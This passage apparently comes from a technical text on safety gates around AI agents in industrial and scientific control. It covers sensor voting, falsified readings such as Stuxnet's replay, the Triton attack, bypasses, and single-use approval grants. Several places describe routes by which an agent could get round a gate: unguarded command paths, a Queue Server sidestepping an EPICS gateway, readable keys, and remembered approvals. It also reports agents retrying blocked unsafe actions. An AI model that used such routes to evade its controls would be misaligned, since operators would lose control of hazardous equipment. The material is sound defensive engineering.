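A gate set to block feed when the level reading was above 80 percent would have blocked it in the morning but allowed it just after one o'clock, when the reading was 78 percent and the tower was almost full. A check for impossible values would not have helped either, because 78 percent is an ordinary reading.

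A mass balance would have exposed the error early. About 20,000 barrels a day, or roughly 130 cubic metres an hour, flowed into a tower with a cross-section of roughly 11 square metres. With nothing leaving, the level had to rise by more than 11 metres an hour, so 15 minutes of feed was enough to raise it through the transmitter's whole range. The control system displayed the flow in and the flow out on different screens and did not compare them.

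### Voting between three sensors

Plants often guard against a bad sensor by installing three and acting when any two agree. In a two-out-of-three vote on a high level, a single stuck transmitter cannot prevent a trip by reading low or cause one by reading high.

Suppose each transmitter has a 1 percent chance of reading falsely low at the moment when the tank needs a trip. The vote fails if two or three of them do:

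3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

For false trips, suppose each transmitter sticks at a high value once in ten years and technicians repair it within three days. Among three transmitters, that happens 0.3 times a year. The plant trips needlessly only if one of the other two also sticks high during those three days:

0.3 · 0.2 · (3/365) ≈ 0.0005 a year

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real high level | False trips a year |
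|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Two, either can trip | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Two, both must agree | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

With two transmitters, the designer must choose whether to reduce missed trips or false ones. Three transmitters keep both low, but the plant has to buy and maintain two more instruments than it would with a single transmitter. The advantage shrinks during a repair, when the plant runs on the two remaining transmitters for a few days, and somebody has to decide beforehand which two-transmitter arrangement to use.

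When a gate needs a number, the equivalent of voting is to take the median. If three sensors read 3.41, 3.44 and 2.10 metres, the gate uses 3.41. One wrong sensor can't move the median outside the range of the two good readings. The software should also raise an alarm about the 2.10 reading, because the median would no longer be reliable if a second sensor failed.

As with the two shutdown chains, if 5 percent of faults were common, they would outweigh the independent ones and add 0.0005 to the chance of a missed trip. At Texas City, an extreme case, three transmitters of the same type, with the same calibration and all under liquid, would all have read 78 percent. The vote would have been unanimous, and an operator might have trusted it more than a single reading. Three moisture sensors that age alike in a hot kiln would likewise drift together.

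### Sensors of different kinds and balances

Sensors that measure in different ways are less likely to share a fault. A pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank calculates the level from the weight of the liquid above it, so a change in density causes a false reading, as it did with the Texas City transmitter. A radar gauge on the roof times an echo from the surface, so density hardly affects it, although foam can. If the liquid becomes a fifth less dense than the pressure gauge is calibrated for, a level of 3.5 metres reads as 2.8 on that gauge and still as 3.5 on the radar.

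Different sensors also disagree when nothing is seriously wrong. A little foam may make the two gauges differ by 10 centimetres whenever the tank fills quickly, and a gate that trips on a difference of 5 centimetres will then stop the plant. A tolerance of 15 centimetres avoids those trips but also lets through real errors of up to 15 centimetres. Different sensors can still share a power supply, a network or a wrong figure for the height of the tank, so a single fault can cause both to give wrong readings or stop reporting.

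A balance checks sensors against the laws of conservation. For the tank, with floor area A and flows in and out, the level should change by

Δh = (inflow − outflow) · Δt / A

A mass balance can check a level gauge. If 2.0 cubic metres of liquid a minute flow into a tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres and 1.5 flow out, the level should rise by 5 centimetres a minute. The gauge that stuck before the Buncefield explosion would have failed this check if the control room had had a direct reading of the inflow. An energy balance can check a temperature sensor in the same way. A 70-kilowatt heater warms a tonne of water by about 1 °C a minute, so a sensor that shows a steady 80 °C for ten minutes at full power is suspect unless something is removing the heat.

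Flow meter errors limit what the balance can detect. If each meter may be off by 2 percent, the calculated difference between the flows may be off by 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 cubic metres a minute, or 7 millimetres of level a minute. The check catches a stuck gauge within minutes because the mismatch grows by 50 millimetres a minute. It cannot catch a gauge that drifts by 5 millimetres a minute, even though that gauge is off by 0.3 metres after an hour. Waiting longer doesn't help because the meter error accumulates too. A threshold below 7 millimetres a minute would catch some of these drifts, but it would also trip the plant on harmless meter errors.

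A mismatch does not show which instrument is wrong, and it may come from a leak even when all the instruments are right. This matters little for a gate, because a faulty instrument and a leak are both good reasons to stop admitting more flow until someone has checked.

### Falsified readings

An attacker can choose false values that pass the checks, for example by replaying real readings recorded earlier. In the Stuxnet attack on Iranian uranium centrifuges, discovered in 2010, part of the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it manipulated the equipment, according to Ralph Langner's analysis of the code.

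Balance checks make it harder, but not impossible, to falsify readings undetected. For example, 2 cubic metres a minute may be entering the tank while the outlet is blocked. If the attacker freezes only the level reading, the balance fails. If the attacker also reports an outflow of 2 cubic metres a minute, the balance holds while the tank overflows. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter proved a general version of this for power grids in 2009. Grid operators fit their readings z to a model z = Hx, where x is the state of the grid, and distrust readings that differ too much from the fitted values. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings, for any c, shifts the estimated state by c and leaves that difference unchanged.

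Cryptography protects readings on their way to the gate. The transmitter computes a code from each value, its time and a secret key, and the gate rejects any message whose code doesn't match. An expired key blocks good readings, which is another source of false trips. If all the transmitters share a key, anyone who steals it can forge readings from any of them. The code also can't detect tampering at the sensor itself, such as someone heating a temperature sensor with a hot-air gun. An attacker on the network can't alter readings from a sensor that has its own wire to the shutdown system, and this is the stronger defence where the hazard justifies the cost.

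### When a reading is missing

A gate should block a request when a reading it needs is missing, but it first has to detect that the reading is missing. Many transmitters send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. An empty tank gives 4 milliamps and a broken wire gives 0, so the receiver can tell them apart. Software can easily erase this difference by replacing missing values with a level of zero, in which case the gate treats the tank as empty and allows full flow. One such program can send the same false zero to every check in the plant.

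When the level reading is missing, the gate should refuse to increase the tank's inflow but still allow a decrease, which can only make the tank safer. If it blocked both, an agent couldn't close the valve when closing it mattered most. In a plant where neither direction is clearly safe, a missing reading has to trigger the fallback.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives some idea of the drawbacks of strictness, although it concerns unclear situations in general. It compared two control configurations around a language-model agent, with 72 episodes for each. A third of the episodes were normal, a third ambiguous and a third "drifting".

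| Outcome of 72 episodes | Looser configuration | Stricter configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 52 | 54 |
| Hazardous action carried out | 16 | 0 |
| Person took over | 4 | 18 |

The stricter configuration blocked nothing in the normal episodes, so it disrupted only the unclear ones, where people took over in 18 of 48. The agent also made 64 unsafe attempts under it, compared with 28 under the looser one, and used more than twice as much text, probably because a blocked agent tries again. The test's own rules defined which attempts were unsafe, so the zero has the same weakness as the fixed program's 15 out of 15.

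The language model in these tests often supplied related facts along with its first proposal. If a reading is missing, the gate must not take the value from such a statement, because the value would then come from the learned policy that the gate is meant to check.

A person who takes over needs the missing reading just as much. To get it for a tank, they may have to walk out and look at the sight glass, a window in the side that shows the liquid directly. The tower at Texas City had a sight glass, but it was too dirty to read.

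## Who can change the boundary, and which routes go round it

The gate on the invented 10-square-metre tank starts closing the inlet at 3.5 metres when the inflow is at its maximum. If wear slows the valve so that it takes five minutes to close instead of three, the setting should be lowered to 3.3 metres. Someone needs access to make that change, and the same access would let them raise the setting to 3.9 metres.

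Someone must be able to revise a safety limit, because it becomes wrong as the plant changes. But if anybody can revise it in a minute, it gives little protection against mistakes, production deadlines or intruders. Strict controls on changes also slow down repairs to the protection itself. The Triton malware attacked Schneider Electric's safety controllers in 2017, and the company released a corrected version in June 2018. Nearly four years later, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that vulnerable older versions were still in use.

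### Keeping a limit in place

Plants have several ways to stop unapproved changes, and each leaves something open.

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in firmware or a separate controller | Edits from the agent's computer, even if an intruder controls it | Errors in the firmware, which take a long time to correct |
| Physical key switch | Program changes over the network while the key is in the run position | A key left in the program position |
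| Signed and versioned limits | Altered or outdated files | A wrong limit that an authorized engineer has signed |
| Separate credentials | Changes made with the agent's own account | An engineer's password stored where the agent can read it |
| Two-person approval | A slip or misuse by one person | A second person who signs without checking |
| Comparison of the running logic with the approved copy | Changes that would otherwise stay unnoticed | Whatever happens before the next comparison |

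A digital signature lets the gate check who approved a file of limits. The engineer's computer calculates the signature from the file and a private key. The gate holds only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. It should load a file only if the signature is valid and

n_new > n_loaded

where n is a version number inside the signed file. Without the second condition, somebody could reload last year's file, which still carries a genuine signature, and put the worn valve's limit back at 3.5 metres. If engineers later replace the valve and want the old value back, they sign it again under a new number. The file also has to name its tank, because the gate would otherwise accept a properly signed limit for a taller one.

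None of this helps if the agent can read the private key. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, a paper from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, recommends keeping credentials inside the service that needs them. It also recommends running agent-generated code under an account with few rights, in an environment that exposes only the files and network addresses the work requires. That environment's configuration becomes part of the boundary and needs the same review as any other safety-related code.

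Two-person approval is weaker than it looks when the second person trusts the first. Suppose each reviewer misses one wrong limit in ten. If they check independently, both miss it one time in 100. If the second signs without looking half the time, the figure becomes

0.1 · (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.055

or about one in 18. Giving the second person a different job helps. For the worn valve, the first engineer could calculate the new limit and the second could test the loaded gate, which should admit full flow at 3.2 metres and refuse it at 3.4.

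Comparing the running logic with an approved copy catches changes that bypassed all of this. A separate computer reads the program back from the controller, calculates its fingerprint and raises an alarm if the fingerprint differs from the approved one. But the controller could supply a false copy, and so could the engineering workstation through which the program is often read. Stuxnet, the malware that replayed old sensor values, also hid its changes from engineers who viewed the program through an infected workstation. A physical test is harder to falsify. If technicians feed the SIS a simulated pressure of 10.1 bar and the valve stays open, something is wrong even if the fingerprint matches.

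### Triton: a safety controller left open to programming

In 2017, attackers moved through the business and operational networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware called Triton on its safety system, according to the FBI. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. Triton targeted one model of safety controller, Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon, and gave the attackers complete remote control of the equipment that was supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency.

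The malware needed both unrestricted access to the safety network and the controller's key switch in the PROGRAM position, according to a copy of CISA's advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE. The attack would have failed if the safety network had been unreachable or the key had been in the run position. In Automation World's *Transparency, Collaboration Required to Fight Cyber Threats*, Gary Williams of Schneider Electric confirmed that the key was in the PROGRAM position during operation, which he attributed to human error.

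Turning the key back would not have removed the malware. Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes an analysis by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, which found that the altered controller would run the attackers' code in any key position, including RUN. Because the key can only prevent changes to a program, not undo them, a plant that finds a key in the wrong position also has to check the controller's software.

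The plant survived partly because the attackers made mistakes. Several controllers detected an anomaly, which the FBI attributes to bugs in the malware, and put the facility into a safe state. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes the trigger as a failed code validation, an internal version of the comparison in the table. Investigators found the malware while examining the shutdown. Without those bugs, the malware might have stayed in place until the plant needed its safety system.

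A disabled safety system does no damage while the process behaves normally. ICS-CERT, quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017), makes this point and adds that the malware could be very damaging if combined with an attack on the process. An ordinary surge could take the place of that attack. In the invented pressure vessel, where an agent holds the setpoint at 9.7 bar, a surge reaches the trip limit about once a month.

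The FBI's recommendations address both causes. For the network, it recommends an isolated safety network, engineering workstations that connect to nothing else, and a one-way gateway for programs that need the safety system's data. For the key, it recommends locked cabinets, a change procedure for the key position, regular audits of the physical keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in PROGRAM mode. The Canadian alert of December 2017 gave much the same advice, taken from the security section of the controllers' own installation guides. The plant therefore probably had a written rule about the key, but such a rule works only if people follow it. The alarm is the better control because it shows the lapse to people who were not involved in it.

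An owner could go further and have the alarm operate the switch outside the agent's control, so that the switch stops passing on the agent's setpoints whenever a safety controller is open to programming. This would usually happen during maintenance, when conventional control is a sensible choice anyway.

### Changing a limit on purpose

A legitimate revision goes through a procedure the industry calls management of change. The US rule on process safety requires written procedures for any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, except replacing a part with an equivalent one. Before the change, the owner has to settle its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who authorizes it.

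For the worn valve, the technical basis is the measured closing time, which gives the 3.3-metre limit. The effect on safety includes the effect on anything else that depends on the water level, such as a pump that needs a minimum depth. The operating instructions and the model in the gate's digital twin both need the new limit. The change lasts until somebody replaces the valve, so the record should give the replacement as the end of the change.

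There is some evidence that poorly controlled changes cause accidents. In *Out of Control*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and attributed 7 mainly to changes after commissioning. It attributed another 15 mainly to a wrong or incomplete specification, so the limit or the logic was unsuitable from the start. The sample is small and dates from the 1990s. Freezing the original design would have prevented some of the 7 incidents, but it would also have kept the specification errors behind the other 15.

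A partial way out is to make tightening a limit easier than loosening it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, build this into a scheme for authorizing AI agents' actions. It has two sets of rules, a root policy and an operational policy. The operational policy may add conditions, but it can't remove, weaken or reinterpret a condition in the root policy. For the tank, this would mean

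limit in force = min(root limit, shift limit)

The root limit of 3.5 metres is stored in the controller, and changing it requires a key and two signatures. A shift supervisor who notices the slow valve at night can lower the shift limit to 3.3 metres immediately, and engineers can review the change in the morning. The supervisor can't raise the effective limit to 3.9 metres, because the lower of the two limits applies, and that would still be 3.5. The ceiling on the sputtering agent's permissions worked the same way.

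The scheme works only where one direction is clearly safer. Lowering the highest permitted flow protects the tank but may overheat an exchanger that needs at least 0.5 cubic metres a minute. Changes to limits like these need a full review in both directions. Tightening a limit too far also causes needless refusals.

Some changes affect the boundary without altering its code or limits. For example, if the owner replaces the agent's language model, the new one may operate much closer to the trip point. It is safer to put the replacement through management of change, with a check on how often the shutdown system acts in the following weeks, than to treat the new model as an equivalent part, as a purchasing department might.

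*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared check for agents that use phones and office software, where new rules take effect without any change to the agents. This helps when an agent starts doing something harmful, but a single bad rule also reaches every agent at once. The account that installs rules therefore needs stronger protection than any of the agents' accounts.

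### Temporary bypasses

Technicians can't repair a pressure transmitter while it is guarding a vessel, so they bypass it. During the bypass, the shutdown function doesn't exist. If b is the fraction of operating time in bypass, and nothing else takes over the protection, the average probability of failure on demand becomes

PFDavg ≈ λτ/2 + b

For the invented vessel, λτ/2 is 0.005. Two days of bypass a year add about 0.0055, which brings the total to 0.0105, just outside the SIL 2 range. The formula assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which is optimistic because people often bypass protection during startups and repairs, when the process is least steady.

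IEC 61511 permits continued operation with a bypassed device only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. For a level transmitter, this might mean posting a person at the tank's sight glass to report the level by radio. If the plant uses an agent, an obvious additional measure is to withdraw the agent's write access until the bypass is removed. The agent's credentials should never allow it to create or extend a bypass.

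Each bypass also needs an end time that takes effect automatically. A typical sequence for an eight-hour repair might be:

1. The technician requests the bypass, with the reason, the substitute protection and the end time.
2. A second person approves it, and the operators' screens show it for as long as it lasts.
3. An alarm sounds an hour before the end, because protection that returns to an unfinished repair may trip the plant.
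4. At the end time, the protection returns unless somebody other than the technician has approved an extension.

A bypass that has been extended six times has become a permanent change without being reviewed as one. The plant can set a limit, such as two extensions, after which keeping the bypassed function off requires the full change procedure.

The Piper Alpha disaster shows how a bypass can be used more often than its purpose requires. On the night of 6 July 1988, the North Sea platform's fire pumps were on manual start to protect divers, who could have been sucked into the pumps' intakes. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen found that the crew switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water, even if no diver was near the intakes. After the first explosion, nobody managed to reach the pumps and start them, and 167 people died. It is uncertain how much the water would have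 helped. A bypass that applied only while a diver was near an intake would have protected the divers just as well and left the pumps on automatic much of the time.

The 2008 explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers. Interlocks were supposed to keep a reactive chemical out of a vessel until the solvent in it was hot enough. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had bypassed these interlocks during the startup. The limit was sound, but bypassing it had become routine, which the Board traced partly to a heater that struggled to reach the required temperature. Repeated bypasses of the same safety function are a sign that either the limit or the equipment needs to change.

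### Why false trips lead people to disable protection

Suppose a vessel's protection trips falsely 20 times a year, and a real emergency comes once in ten years. The share of trips that are real is

0.1 / (20 + 0.1) ≈ 0.005

so an operator who assumes that every trip is false will be right 99.5 percent of the time. If better sensors cut the false trips to one in ten years, half of all trips would be real, and the same assumption would be reckless.

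The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine stopped so often that operators got used to overriding the stops. According to Leveson and Turner's investigation, a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. After many of these stops, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row. One operator testified that she had become used to the messages. When the machine stopped with an unfamiliar fault code after a massive overdose, pressing the key again was the normal response.

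False trips may also have helped the attackers behind Triton. The FBI says they used the malware in June 2017 and again in August. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said in 2019 that the plant had treated the June shutdown as an equipment fault and restarted.

People often bypass protection deliberately when it interferes with their work. A 2006 report by Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that people had defeated about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The estimate comes from a survey of one industry, and a guard on a lathe is easier to defeat than a certified shutdown system. But operators have the same reason to look for an override when a gate blocks good commands because the target is exactly at the limit.

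A rule against bypasses does not remove the motive for them, so the owner also has to count false trips, find their causes and make somebody responsible for reducing them. Improving the measurements is often the cheapest way to start. In the earlier example, three voting transmitters cut false trips from one every ten years to one every 2,000 years.

### Every route to the equipment

This protection covers only commands that pass through the check, and a plant has many other routes to its valves. In the tank example, the inlet valve might accept commands from the agent's gate, the operators' screens, an engineer's laptop, a supplier's remote-maintenance connection and a forgotten script that a former employee wrote. The valve also has a handwheel. If any of these can open the valve at 3.8 metres, the design fails Anderson's requirement that the check always apply.

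Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, whose guarantee excludes any action that doesn't pass through the instrumented software. Attackers may also get faster at finding unguarded routes. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in laboratory tests Booz Allen Hamilton published in October 2026, frontier AI models achieved all eight attack objectives on an isolated industrial network, with people approving every physical action.

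The Argonne paper on scientific facilities describes the problem most concretely. The instruments it covers run on EPICS, the control-system toolkit, and many use a program called the Bluesky Queue Server to carry out measurement plans. An agent can connect to the Queue Server through the BAIT MCP tool. Its requests to read a motor's position run in the background, even during a measurement. A request to move the motor needs the single slot in which the Queue Server runs plans, so the Queue Server refuses the move while a measurement occupies that slot.

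This works whatever the agent intends but, as the paper states, only for requests that go through the Queue Server. The Queue Server can't detect a command typed by hand, a second EPICS program or an operator nudging the motor, and the design assumes that nothing else controls the instrument. BAIT MCP also has no step for human approval, because its developers leave that to the software that runs the agent. If that software doesn't include one either, the agent can move the instrument without human review.

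The paper proposes a single lock covering every route that can change the instrument's state. The lock sits as close to the hardware as possible while still being on the path shared by agents, screens, notebooks and scripts. Only the current holder of the lock can move the instrument. The lock records who holds it and for what purpose, expires safely if the holder crashes, and lets an operator take it back. Programs that use EPICS directly remain outside the Queue Server's protection unless the facility puts the lock in the common control layer or in firmware.

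A second device, an EPICS gateway, sits between the agent's computer and the control system and exposes a named list of channels, which are read-only unless a task requires writing. A script that opens its own EPICS connection from the agent's computer still has to go through the gateway, so changing the agent's code can't lift the restriction. The gateway can also log the agent's traffic and limit its rate. It doesn't stop a scientist at another computer from moving the same motor at the same time, which is what the lock is for.

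Combining the gateway with the Queue Server can leave a gap that the paper does not discuss. If the Queue Server runs on another computer with its own connection to EPICS, the agent's write requests through it bypass the gateway. The agent could then move a motor that the gateway's list forbids. To prevent this, the facility would have to apply the same list in the Queue Server or enforce it at a lower level of the control system.

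Each experiment station at the Advanced Photon Source has its own equipment, but the accelerator is a single system with a few million channels, and every station depends on it. Because the facility can't confine an agent to one part of the accelerator, a platform called Osprey checks each write against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel. Most of the agents' work there is read-only, and they act on the machine only in well-defined measurement procedures.

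These are recommendations from people who run such systems, and the paper reports no attempt to get round the lock or the gateway. An owner can test the principle at little cost by listing every account, program and cable that can reach the tank's valve, then trying a forbidden but harmless command from each one while the tank is empty. If a command succeeds, either that route needs closing or a check needs to be placed nearer the valve. Turning the handwheel will always work, and only an overflow pipe protects against that.

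### Between the check and the action

Even when a request takes the right route, the gate's verdict can be out of date by the time the equipment acts. Suppose the tank stands at 3.3 metres with its outlet blocked and an inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute. The agent asks for full flow. The limit for full flow is 3.5 metres, so the gate admits the request and passes it to an operator for approval. The operator approves it four minutes later, when the level is 3.7 metres. If the valve then opened to full flow, another 5 cubic metres would enter before it could close again. That would be enough to raise the level to 4.2 metres, and the tank is only 4.0 metres high.

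A single-use grant deals with most of this delay. In the scheme that Wu and colleagues describe, approval doesn't carry out a command and doesn't give the agent a general permission. It creates a grant for one exact action, which the equipment's interface has to redeem before acting. Applied to the tank, it could work like this:

1. The gate checks the request and issues a grant for an inflow of exactly 2.0 cubic metres a minute, under version 7 of the limits, valid for 60 seconds.
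2. When the interface is about to write the value, it presents the grant.
3. A check on the protected side confirms that the command is identical, that version 7 is still in force, and that a fresh level reading is below 3.5 metres.
4. In the same indivisible step, it marks the grant as used. Only then does the interface write the value.

The operator's approval after four minutes would fail at the third step, because the grant has expired and the level is too high. If engineers had lowered the limit to 3.3 metres in the meantime, the version number would no longer match. Changing the approved request to 2.1 would also invalidate the approval.

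The system has to check that a grant is unused and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise, two copies of a command that arrive together could both pass the check before the grant is marked. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials of 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem the same grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each. In another 100 trials, they tried to redeem a grant and cancel it at the same time, and every trial ended in a valid state.

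The scheme classifies each required piece of evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence counts towards approval. An expired level reading therefore blocks the action just as a missing one does.

The evidence for the scheme is still thin. Its designers work for a security company, and they tested it on financial transfers, with the grants held in a computer's memory. They claim only that the specified part can run, and they say the scheme doesn't guarantee that evidence is true or that every action passes through the check. A plant would also need to decide what happens when the computer restarts and loses its record of used grants. Cancelling every outstanding grant is the safe choice, though a few requests would have to be repeated.

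The Argonne paper recommends the same principle for human approval. An approval should apply to a specific change to a specific target under stated conditions, and the system should check those conditions again before it acts. An agent's memory of an earlier approval must not authorize a later action. This matters particularly for language models, because an agent that finds "the operator agreed to full flow" in its notes may treat it as permission the following week.

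A grant can't remove the last part of the delay, which is the time the valve takes to move. The interlocks in the machine's own controller have to handle that part, as with the light curtain.

Lost replies also remain a problem, as on the sputtering machine, because an agent that doesn't know whether the valve moved can ask for a new grant and repeat the command. A repeated command to set the inflow to 1.5 cubic metres a minute still leaves it at 1.5, but two commands to raise it by 0.5 from 1.0 bring it to 2.0, even though each has a valid grant.
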